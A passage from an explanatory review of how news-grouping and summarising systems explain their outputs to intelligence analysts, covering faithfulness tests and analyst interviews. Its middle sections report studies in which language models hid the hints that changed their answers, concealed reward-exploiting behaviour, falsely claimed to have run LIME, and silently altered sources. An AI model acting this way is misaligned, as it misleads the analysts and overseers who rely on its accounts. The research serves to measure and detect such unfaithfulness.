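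With only 13 crises, the true correlation could plausibly range from about −0.2 to 0.8. Even a low correlation would not prove the language model wrong, because DBCV measures distances between embeddings, and two passages can be close together without being about the same thing. The researchers chose the grouping settings that gave the highest average of the two scores. They report no human ratings of the groups, so it is unclear which score an analyst should trust when the two conflict.

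### Writing the description first

Wang and colleagues write the descriptions before forming the groups, which reverses the usual order. One language model reads a sample of the texts along with the user's goal, such as grouping by topic or by location, and proposes 30 or more descriptions. Another model judges whether each text fits each description. The user chooses the number of groups, and an optimisation program selects that many descriptions so that each text fits exactly one where possible. It adds a penalty of 1 for each text that fits none and, in the usual setting, 0.5 for each extra description a text fits.

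The description then defines the group. A report on the depot should not match the description "reports the explosion at the chemical plant", but it would match "reports an explosion in the port city". The method therefore avoids the false merge only if it selects narrow enough descriptions.

To test the descriptions, the researchers showed crowd workers a text and two descriptions, one of the text's own group and one of another group, and asked which was more closely related to the text. The majority of three workers chose correctly 80% of the time. With keyword lists as descriptions, the majority was correct 71% of the time for groups based on embeddings and 56% for groups from a topic model, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. But each method formed its own groups, so the differences may partly reflect better groups rather than better descriptions. The new method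 also left about a third of the texts ungrouped, while the others grouped every text.

An appendix compares the descriptions with known categories. The researchers paired each category with one group and calculated an F1 score, which is 100 if the two contain exactly the same texts and 0 if they share none.

| Texts | Known category | Description of the paired group | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | Village | villages and towns | 99 |
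| Encyclopedia entries | Animal | lakes | 3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | Artist | rivers | 0 |
| New York Times articles | Politics | war and weapons | 68 |
| New York Times articles | Science | climate change | 28 |
| Artificial texts in four styles | Screenplay | news article | 42 |
| Artificial texts in four styles | Rap | instructional text | 22 |

Some of these results are not as bad as they look. The method produced no separate group for artists, but every category had to be paired with a group, so "Artist" was paired with an unrelated one that the method had described as rivers. "Climate change" could even describe its group perfectly, because a group that contained nothing but science articles, but only 16% of all science articles, would also score 28.

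Grouping by writing style failed more seriously. The user wanted to group texts by style, but the model described one group as "instructional text", and the scores were not far from the 27 expected from random groups. When GPT-4 proposed the descriptions, the one paired with rap mentioned rhymes and rhythm, and the score rose to 49.

A group can have a correct description and still leave out most of what belongs in it. When the researchers supplied the description "Artist" themselves, the checking model accepted only 26% of the entries about artists, though it accepted almost no others. An analyst who opened that group would find artists but would not know that most of the entries about artists were missing. The checking model was small even for 2023, and its instructions were to answer "no" when uncertain. A current model would probably miss fewer entries.

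### Who decides that a name is right?

For CLUE, one trained undergraduate judged the names of 50 groups, marking 33 as correct, 11 as wrong and 6 as new types not on the dataset's list. The student looked at the same five central sentences that GPT-4 Turbo had read, so this check cannot catch a name that fits those sentences but misdescribes the rest of the group.

Maitra and colleagues also report that, on the same news collection, the group names were very close to the dataset's own labels, with an average similarity of 0.95. But the method also labels every sentence with the name of its group, and only 46% of those labels were correct, so a good group name often described the sentences in the group badly. The similarity was this high partly because the prompt included the correct labels for the five sentences, which a live news system would not have. Without those labels, it fell to 0.74.

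One group was named "Conflict: Use-Conventional-Force", although its central sentences discuss weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and North Korea's nuclear programme. The paper counts this name as similar in meaning to the dataset's label, "Conflict: Attack". An analyst who followed nuclear weapons but not conventional conflicts would skip this group because of its name.

The names also affect the groups. If the names and definitions of two groups have a similarity above 0.85, CLUE merges the groups and keeps one of the old names at random. An analyst may then see a name that the model wrote for only part of the merged group. With a threshold of 0.55, so many groups merged that only one of the eight main event types was left.

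A newer model may not name groups much better. In a comparison of models on the naming task, GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 and the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90. The scores may be close because both models received the same five sentences, or because the score measures similarity to the dataset's labels, so a better name in different words can lose points.

*Agentopic* (Kok-Shun, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents. One names the topics in each article and explains its choice, while others check the names, sort them into a hierarchy and describe the resulting groups. From 2,225 BBC articles, the system produced 2,045 topics on six levels. The hierarchy included a "Sports and Athletics" group inside another group with the same name. The paper calls the topics coherent based on "manual inspection", but does not report who inspected them, how many they looked at or what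 counted as coherent.

Agentopic also achieved an F1 score of 0.95, the same as GPT-4.1 on its own, when choosing among the BBC's five categories. Because the system was given those categories, the score doesn't show whether the names it invented describe their groups. Kok-Shun and colleagues acknowledge that plausible explanations may hide wrong topics. Whether the written reasons match how the model chose is a separate problem. The narrative-map study did ask users about its storyline names, with mixed results.

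### Unsupported statements in summaries

A summary can include the dates and places that a name leaves out, so it is more likely to expose a false merge, but it can also contain more mistakes. Before building *NTS-CoT*, a method for writing news timelines, the researchers asked volunteers to check summaries for errors. The volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of 1,500 summaries of single articles and missing information in 23.7% of 300 summaries that combined reports for one date.

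In one example, an older timeline method produced a summary in which the US Senate voted to convict President Bill Clinton in 1999. The Senate actually acquitted him. The summary had the right date, people and charges, so nothing in it would have prompted an analyst to check the verdict.

To prevent such mistakes, NTS-CoT has the language model list the event, the people involved, the place, the date and the result before it writes each summary. Three students compared 217 of its summaries with the older method's for the same dates. They preferred the new ones 68% of the time for faithfulness and 54% for completeness. The comparison did not measure how many of the new summaries still contained errors. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models probably make fewer mistakes.

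The summaries also determine the groups, but the paper does not report how often the model correctly judged whether two summaries described the same event. After grouping, the model looks for causal links between the reports, on the assumption that events in one group may have caused one another. In a correct group this can add useful context. For example, the model added the reason, medical treatment, to a statement that Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, had arrived in the United States.

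In the port-city group, the same instruction could lead the model to write that the fire at the chemical plant had set off an explosion at a fireworks depot. That would be false, and it would give the analyst a good reason to think the articles belonged together. Leaving out the causal step hardly changed how closely the timelines matched those written by experts, so a developer who is unsure about the groups could drop it.

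### What a citation lets an analyst check

The humanitarian reporting system adds citations to its statements, each with the original paragraph, the document's title and a link. To test them, annotators checked 983 statements and 1,146 citations in 130 answers. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* reports that the cited passages fully supported 76.4% of the statements. The paper gives two conflicting figures for statements with full or partial support, 86.6% in its text and 82% implied by its table. The researchers classified the faulty citations as incorrect (5.1% of all citations), supporting the statement only by inference (4.5%), unnecessary (4.3%) or involving invented content (3.0%).

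An average answer contains between seven and eight statements. Even with the higher figure, only about a third of answers would be free of unsupported statements if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in the worst answers, so the real share of error-free answers may be higher, but an analyst should still expect to find unsupported statements in many answers.

The software can also change a citation after the model has written the answer. It scores each retrieved passage, giving a weight of 0.8 to the words the passage shares with the statement and 0.2 to its similarity to the original question. The final citation may therefore point to a passage that resembles the statement rather than the one the model used. This is risky when events are similar. For example, "The explosion at the depot injured eight people" and "The explosion at the plant injured eight people" share six of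 their eight distinct words.

An analyst who opens a citation can check that the source exists, who published it and when, and whether the passage supports the statement. These checks would catch the mistake about Clinton, but they don't show whether the source is right or whether other articles in the group contradict it. Citations also don't help an analyst find facts that a summary leaves out, because those facts have no citations.

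Citations are not much help with a false merge either. Suppose a summary of the port-city group reads, "The explosion injured nine people. Investigators blame badly stored fireworks." The statement about injuries cites a report on the plant, and the statement about fireworks cites a report on the depot. An annotator who checked the citations one at a time could correctly mark both statements as fully supported. But the summary implies that both statements are about the same explosion, which neither source supports. To find this mistake, the analyst has to compare the two sources. Software could make this easier by displaying the date and place of the reported event next to each citation.

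## Do the stated reasons match how the decision was made?

An analyst can check a citation by opening the source, but cannot check a stated reason this way because it describes what happened inside the software. A stated reason is faithful if it reports what produced the output. Developers test this by changing the article in a way that should affect the output if the reason is true, then running the system again.

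### Deleting the highlighted words

Suppose a classifier gives an article a probability of 0.90 for "outbreak" and highlights a few words as the explanation. A developer deletes those words, and the probability falls to 0.35. The size of the fall is the explanation's comprehensiveness:

0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

The developer then keeps only the highlighted words and deletes the rest. The probability is now 0.80, and the fall from the original is the sufficiency:

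0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both measures in this form. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the label depended on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words are almost enough on their own. (The name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient.)

A comprehensiveness of 0.55 is hard to interpret without the score from deleting the same number of randomly chosen words. DeYoung and colleagues made this comparison for several ways of scoring words, averaging over deletions of between 1% and 50% of each text. They also measured how well the scores agreed with people's highlights. These are their results for film reviews, where "gradients" measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word's embedding.

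| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random scores | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The words LIME selected looked hardly more sensible to people than random ones, but they did best on both tests of faithfulness. Someone choosing a method by how sensible its words looked would have picked attention weights. On a collection of fact-checking claims, however, LIME came first on all three measures, including people's judgments.

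Low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that an explanation is false. If "outbreak" and "epidemic" are each enough for the label, an explanation that highlights only "outbreak" has a comprehensiveness of 0, because "epidemic" keeps the probability at 0.90. Its sufficiency is also 0, which is the best possible score. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes the same difficulty with requests denied for several independent reasons, where fixing one reason doesn't change the decision.

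The two measures can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another method highlights different words in the outbreak article. Deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.20, and keeping only those words lowers it to 0.50. This method's comprehensiveness is 0.70, better than the first method's 0.55, but its sufficiency is 0.40, worse than the first method's 0.10. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity.

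Infidelity measures how accurately the words' scores predict the drop in probability when words are deleted. It is the average squared error of those predictions. In the earlier LIME example, the label "chemical accident" needed both "chemical" and "explosion", and LIME gave each word a score of 0.64. Those two words pass the deletion tests perfectly, with a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0. But deleting either word lowers the probability by 0.80 instead of the predicted 0.64, and deleting both also lowers it by 0.80 instead of the predicted 1.28. With these three deletions weighted equally, infidelity is about 0.09, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.3.

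Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. Sufficiency suits an analyst who plans to read only the highlighted passage. Comprehensiveness is better for a developer who suspects that the classifier relies on something the explanation leaves out, such as the newspaper's name, because deleting the highlighted passage would then leave the label unchanged.

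### Texts the classifier has never seen

With only the highlighted words left, an article might read "cholera ward cases province". Newspapers don't print text like this, so the classifier's training data contained nothing similar. The probability may therefore fall because the text is unusual rather than because the missing words mattered.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject this version of the objection. They argue that for one trained classifier the cause is clear, because the developer removed some words and the same classifier gave a different answer. But they think deletion has a worse problem. The classifier wasn't trained on fragments, so its answer depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers it started from, while people who read an explanation expect it to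 reflect what the classifier learned from articles.

One remedy is to also train the classifier on a copy of each text that has the same label but is missing between 50% and 95% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six collections, but made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed the explanation scores considerably. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Some of the original 0.52 was probably a reaction to odd text, although the retrained classifier may also have learned to use the remaining words better.

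Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea by hiding anything from none to all of the words during training, then running a statistical test of whether the altered texts, as the model processes them, still resemble the training texts. This avoids a problem with an older remedy, which retrained the classifier after each round of deletions and so measured the explanation against a different classifier from the one in use.

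In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) leave the classifier's training unchanged, replace each deleted word with plausible alternatives, and average the results. But when Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from texts, classifiers without special training were regularly more than 10 points less accurate with this method than with the best one. A news organisation that buys its classifier can't retrain it, so its most practical option may be to replace deleted words with the model's own symbol for a hidden word, which was one of the two best methods in that comparison.

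### Explanations that change from run to run

An explanation can fail even before anyone tests it by deleting words from the text. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compared SHAP, LIME and Anchor as ways to explain the decisions of three programs that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Anchor produces rules such as "if the text contains this word, the answer is probably 'machine'".

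The researchers explained each text five times, then explained versions in which a language model had replaced one word without changing the program's decision. The agreement scores in the first two rows of the table run from 0 for chance to 1 for identical explanations. For the last row, they shuffled human-written and machine-written sentences together and checked whether the most important word came from the kind of sentence the program had chosen.

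| Test | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over five runs | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| Agreement after a small edit | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Top word from the right kind of sentence | 69% | 55% | 59% | 57% |

LIME's explanations of the same text had little in common from one run to the next. SHAP would have scored a perfect 1 in the first row for two of the programs, but the third program's own output varies. LIME used at most 1,000 altered copies per text. Using more should make its explanations more consistent, but would take more computing time.

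In the deletion test, removing the ten words SHAP ranked as most important reduced the programs' accuracy by 50%, and removing ten random words reduced it by 51%. SHAP therefore did no better than random selection on this test, although it was clearly the best of the three methods on the shuffled sentences. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that missing words may themselves be a clue to who wrote a text, which would make the deletion test unreliable for this task. Missing words probably affect a topic classifier less, but a developer would need to include random deletions in the comparison to find out.

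### The dispute over attention

Researchers once treated attention, the weights that some neural networks give to words, as a built-in explanation. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace compared these weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting single words. They found little correlation and concluded that attention is not an explanation. As Madsen and colleagues note, Jain and Wallace acknowledged that this argument assumes the other measures are faithful. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation.

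DeYoung and colleagues say that attention weights are not faithful in general, probably because the network mixes each word with its neighbours before computing them. They also cite work in which researchers trained models to have deceptive attention weights. An analyst who sees a heat map of attention should treat it as a hint about where to read.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain a label in ordinary sentences, so there are no highlighted words to delete. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) considers the deletion measures unsuitable for such text. Researchers therefore usually add something to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it.

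In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention it. Those models are long obsolete, but the method is still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls it the simplest way to measure faithfulness without access to a model's internals.

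Researchers at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues, applied it in 2025 to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and extends their design:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
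4. Count how often its working mentions the hint.

The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and a reordering that always put the hinted answer first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length doesn't show that an explanation is honest. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

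Young put 498 questions to twelve openly available models and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation.

DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and scored 39% in one and 74.8% in the other. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so it would be wrong to read the results as a big improvement since 2025. The result also depends on the judging method, even within Young's study. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the working depended on the hint. The other accepted any case with certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

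| Hint | Judged by Claude | Keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

If a model writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then answers B, it has mentioned the hint without stating that the hint affected its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study of the same cases, therefore recommends reporting every faithfulness figure with a precise description of how the researchers judged faithfulness.

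Analysts often see the final answer but not the working behind it, and final answers mention the hint much less often. Using keywords alone, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword counts are crude, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A news system that stores only the model's final explanation discards the more informative text.

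Counting mentions has another flaw, because a model can score well by mentioning everything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an explanation should mention an inserted detail if and only if it changed the decision. Suppose a developer inserts a detail into each of 100 articles and it changes 20 labels. The explanations mention the detail in 15 of those 20 cases and in 40 of the other 80. The mention rate is 75%, which looks respectable. But the correlation between changing the label and getting a mention is

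(15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) ≈ 0.20,

so a mention tells the analyst very little about whether the detail mattered.

### From exam questions to news

Newspaper articles are very different from multiple-choice chemistry questions. One reason to expect worse results with news is that models may not need to reason much about it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which a model's written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. A model can probably recognise a report of a cholera outbreak without written reasoning, so any reasoning it writes may not affect its answer. Deciding whether two long reports describe the same explosion takes more comparison of dates and sites, so the written reasoning could be more faithful there.

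Some of the hints resemble information that a news-monitoring model might receive. The section names and keywords that publishers attach to articles are much like the answer key in the metadata. Showing the model the group's existing label is something like telling it "you chose this answer before", the hint that models acknowledged least often when Claude was the judge.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied classification and reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models short profiles and asked for yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, with an explanation. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a profile that differed in one or two details, both with and without seeing the explanation. Explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Raising accuracy from 80% to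 85%, for example, would close a quarter of the gap.

The explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. At least some information about how a model made its prediction therefore seems to reach its explanation. This counts against *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model lacks access to that information when it writes the explanation.

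Even so, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave the principle of not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation was coherent and would have convinced most readers, and only the second, nearly identical case showed that the principle had not decided the choice. An analyst can run a similar test by changing one detail of an article, such as the date of an outbreak, and having the system label it again.

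The task closest to grouping articles is deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the small Llama 3.1 8B on ten collections of record pairs. Each model gave its decision, scored the importance of each field or word, and proposed a change that would reverse the decision.

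When the researchers made the changes to whole fields that the models had proposed, the decision reversed in 63% to 81% of cases. Methods that search for a change by repeatedly querying the model achieved 82% to 100%. The comparison favours those methods, since some of them stop only once the decision has reversed. But an analyst who reads "these would be separate events if the dates differed" wants that to be true, and the models' own proposals were false in 19% to 37% of cases. The importance scores also changed with the wording of the prompt. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites an earlier study that likewise found word scores from separate methods more faithful than explanations obtained by prompting.

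Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME and gave the formula, but it had not run LIME. In several answers, it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude answered that it had used a rough rule of thumb and had not run the full method.

Perhaps the most worrying result for analysts is that Claude's importance scores were far less faithful when its decision was wrong, which is when an analyst needs them. Including ten worked examples in the prompt removed most of this gap, and the other two models barely showed it. Scores from separate methods were about as faithful for wrong decisions as for right ones, but they need many more calls to the model. As a compromise, the researchers used the model's own explanation to suggest which fields to test, then tested only those. This kept nearly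 all of the faithfulness at roughly a tenth of the cost.

A model summarizing news may also change claims that conflict with its safety training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on such sources when the task was to stick to the source. In 65% of these cases, a Claude Sonnet model labeled the source misinformation in its reasoning and then departed from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning most often covered the document's structure without mentioning the departure. DeepSeek-V3 followed the source 81% of the time. An analyst who monitors state media needs to know what the broadcaster claimed, even if it was false, and reasoning like GPT-4o's would not warn the analyst that the summary had changed the claim.

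The percentages from exam questions therefore don't transfer to news, but models probably leave out or misstate real influences there too, because they did so in all of these tasks. Developers can measure how often this happens in their own system with little effort. They could add a false section tag, "Health", to a few hundred football reports, see which labels change, and count how many of the explanations for those labels mention the tag.

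### Letting a detector decide

Another approach is to have the language model explain a decision made by a separate system instead of its own. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built such a system for industrial sensors. When a reading from a tank or heated vessel looks abnormal, conventional statistical detectors attribute it to a change in the process, a failed instrument or data corrupted in transit, or leave the cause undetermined. The language model receives the decision and the evidence, and only writes the explanation.

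Six rules then check the text before an operator sees it:

- It must be in the required format.
- It must name the cause the detectors chose.
- Every number must appear in the evidence, allowing for rounding.
- The check it recommends must suit that cause.
- No sentence may assert a different cause.
- It may have at most 80 words.

If a text breaks any rule, or the model fails to respond, the operator gets a fixed template filled in from the evidence.

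Klymenko ran 260 simulated incidents through five combinations of model and software, using four small models that run on a single graphics card. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four lacked a closing bracket. When the models had to choose the cause themselves from the same evidence, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. Larger models might do better, but Klymenko did not test any.

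The 99.7% pass rate shows that the models followed the rules, which is easier than explaining a decision faithfully. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations and found 46 faithful to the evidence. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%, and Klymenko, who built the system, is not the ideal judge of it. Two explanations wrongly gave the 40 seconds between the first trigger and the decision as the length of a fault, and the rule allowed this because the number appeared in the evidence.

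Some accepted explanations also contained almost no information. The smallest model quoted a measurement in only 14% of its texts, and most of its texts that Klymenko rated just restated what the cause means. The largest model quoted a measurement in 65%, but took 15 seconds per explanation, compared with a quarter of a second for the smallest. In the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, every accepted explanation repeated the wrong cause, as the rules required.

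This design is easiest to try on news alerts, because the system already decides them by comparing a count with a baseline. The evidence for the tuberculosis alert would be "12 articles, 4 distinct reports, 4 expected", together with the disease, the country and the dates. A rule could reject any explanation that contains another number, disease or place. It would have to recognise "a dozen" as 12 and match place names across languages, which a sensor system never has to do.

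Groups of articles need stricter rules, because checking each fact separately would not catch a port-city summary that attributes the injuries at the plant to the fireworks at the depot. The system would have to attach every number, cause and date to a particular article and reject sentences that combine articles about different sites or days. Developers would also need a collection of groups with known false merges and raters who had no part in building the system.

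The design also depends on having evidence that can be put into words. For EMM's linking rule, a model could correctly write that one of the nine new articles already belonged to Monday's group. If an embedding model made the decision, the evidence might be only a similarity score and a threshold. The rules should then reject any sentence about what the articles have in common, because the evidence doesn't show that those similarities influenced the score.

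## How do analysts use explanations in their work?

In interviews, analysts say they want explanations mainly so they can tell when a tool is likely to be wrong and can show anyone who asks later how they reached a judgement. Most of the studies are small, and only one involved software that groups news articles, so applying the findings to news monitoring takes some inference.

### Knowing when a tool is wrong

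In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper asked people with experience of naval intelligence about events that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. They analysed nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Whether people understood the tool mattered in eight, including all five about losing trust. The tool's usefulness mattered in six, and errors or false alarms in three.

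One participant recalled a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier who reported a dangerous aerial threat that could not have been there. The sailor did not know that the software was set to classify every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The sailor's section then needed nearly half the deployment to regain the trust of the officer who had received the report. One sentence about that setting would probably have prevented the mistake, but a list of the signals behind this one contact might not have.

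Another participant collected signals intelligence with a tool that was good at flagging signals worth a look but poor at classifying them. Knowing this, the participant relied on it only for flagging. An analyst could likewise treat a news alert as a reason to read something without trusting the alert's label.

Nine stories are too few to show how often explanations matter, and people may remember dramatic failures better than quiet ones. The full study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), also found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in trust. Trust often depended on other people too, such as the AI's developers or people who used its outputs.

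When a tool doesn't explain its outputs, people may come up with their own explanations. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents, each for about an hour. One of them, a Nigerian journalist, used a tool that picks out claims to check during live debates. After watching it work, he concluded that it looked for figures and for words such as "highest" and "lowest".

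Most of the fact-checkers did not much care how tools that find claims to check worked, because missing a claim does little harm and another tool may find it. They wanted far more explanation from tools that judge whether a claim is true or a video is fake. In news monitoring, an analyst may likewise need little explanation for an alert that only suggests articles to read, but much more for a group of articles whose count will appear in a report.

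### Sources, and the time to open them

Eight of the ten fact-checkers said an explanation must include the sources. One American journalist said she would still click through to each source to check that it supported the AI's claim. The fact-checkers also preferred court documents, official statements and raw data to news articles, which contain someone else's interpretation. A fact-checker would therefore probably treat a group of news articles as a list of leads, even if every article in it belonged there.

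Analysts may check sources less as they get used to a system. In *SMARTBOOK*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) built software that groups news by tf-idf and writes situation reports with citations. They interviewed ten military intelligence analysts beforehand, then had them try the software, along with two decision-makers from Canadian government boards. The analysts examined the sources closely at first, but checked less as the system became familiar. Afterwards, eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. Three felt no need for further research before trusting it, and another three did.

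In a separate test with an automatic checker, the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of the statements, and about 65% of the citations were relevant. The checker makes mistakes, and newer models probably cite better. Still, the analysts became less wary after a single session. Gangi Reddy and colleagues describe this as trust building gradually, but it could just as well be the start of over-reliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Two of the analysts said their trust depended on how much harm wrong information could do, which seems a better guide than familiarity with the system.

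The analysts differed in how much control they wanted. Four wanted to influence everything from the choice of sources to the narrative of the report. The other six preferred to let the software work and then review the result as they would a junior colleague's work. The two decision-makers mostly used the summaries and cared more about getting information quickly than about tracing it to its source. This makes the analyst's check more important, because a decision-maker may not repeat it.

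Checking also takes time. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) warns that corroborating AI outputs by hand could use up the time the AI saves. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials, conducted for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. An analyst with forty groups of twenty articles would need more than thirteen hours to read everything at a minute per article. Reading two articles from each group would take 80 minutes, so an explanation that helps the analyst choose the right two is very useful.

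### How much technical detail?

The American journalist once followed a link to find out how a tool worked and got a 20-page academic paper about deep learning. She considered herself fairly technical for a journalist but had no idea what the paper meant. She would rather have known which posts the tool had searched, over what period and with which keywords.

Confidence scores caused similar trouble. The director of a Polish fact-checking organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker wanted a reason with the number, for example that the tool was only 70% sure because its main source was a scientist with several retracted papers. A score without a reason can still be persuasive. An Indian fact-checker who was about half sure that an item was AI-generated became more confident when a tool gave it a high score. Dorton and Harper point out that a commander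 would not accept ".79" from an analyst as an explanation for a finding, and ask why anyone should accept it from software.

Seven of the ten did want technical information about where a tool came from, especially what data its developers had trained it on. The Nigerian journalist had used tools that could not understand his accent. A news analyst has a similar reason to ask which languages and countries the training articles came from.

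Hughes and colleagues also ran an exercise in which 16 senior UK officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using outputs from an imaginary classifier. A minority asked for more detail about how developers had trained and tested the classifier. These participants led the discussion, which excluded less technical officials from parts of it, and one official did not feel confident enough to make any decision. The officials were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could determine the cause. They also wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret themselves.

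The institute proposes providing the detail in layers, with a judgement that anyone can understand and a technical annex for those who ask. Analysts would condense a model's error rates and other measures into its accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into a single confidence rating. That rating would help people decide whether to use a system at all. However, it would describe the system's general record, so it could be high even if the system had just merged two explosions into one event.

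An earlier report from the institute, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (Knack, Carter and Babuta, 2022), drew on consultations with people involved in the field. According to the news site UKAuthority, it recommends different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. For EMM's linking rule, the data scientist might need the 10% setting, the analyst might need the title of the article that both groups share, and the oversight body might need a record of how often such links are wrong.

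### Having to defend a judgement

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021), in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, asked six experienced UK defence analysts to describe a memorable task from start to finish. Several kept a record of their sources, assumptions and caveats. One wanted to be able to answer if someone came back "a month later, or 3 years later" and asked about a judgement. Another described appointing a colleague as devil's advocate and reviewing any point the team could not justify.

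Fact-checkers may have to explain their verdicts to any reader. They publish links to their sources and tools so that readers can repeat the check, and three of them pointed out that this works best with free tools. They also admitted that a published fact-check presents a tidy path to the verdict and leaves out much of the actual research, which can be chaotic. These human explanations are partly justifications too, but readers can at least test them against the sources.

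Analysts remain responsible for their judgements. Hughes and colleagues say that the analysts who write an assessment must evaluate the error rates of any AI it relies on. *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021) likewise discusses algorithmic transparency alongside accountability, collaboration and management. In interviews for *Requirements Elicitation for Memory Preserving User Interfaces* (2025), analysts were open to working with AI if they could understand its reasoning, and they needed documentation that preserved details and context.

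News groups make an analyst's work harder to document because they keep changing. An analyst who reported on Thursday that twenty articles covered one explosion may find two groups on Friday and no record of the original. The articles may also disappear from the web. To defend the report three years later, the analyst would need a saved copy of the original group, with the reason for each link and the relevant passages.

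### Checking one group

Suppose an analyst receives the alert "Explosion shakes port city", which groups twelve reports on the chemical plant with eight on the fireworks depot. The following check combines habits that analysts described in the interviews with steps inferred from how grouping works.

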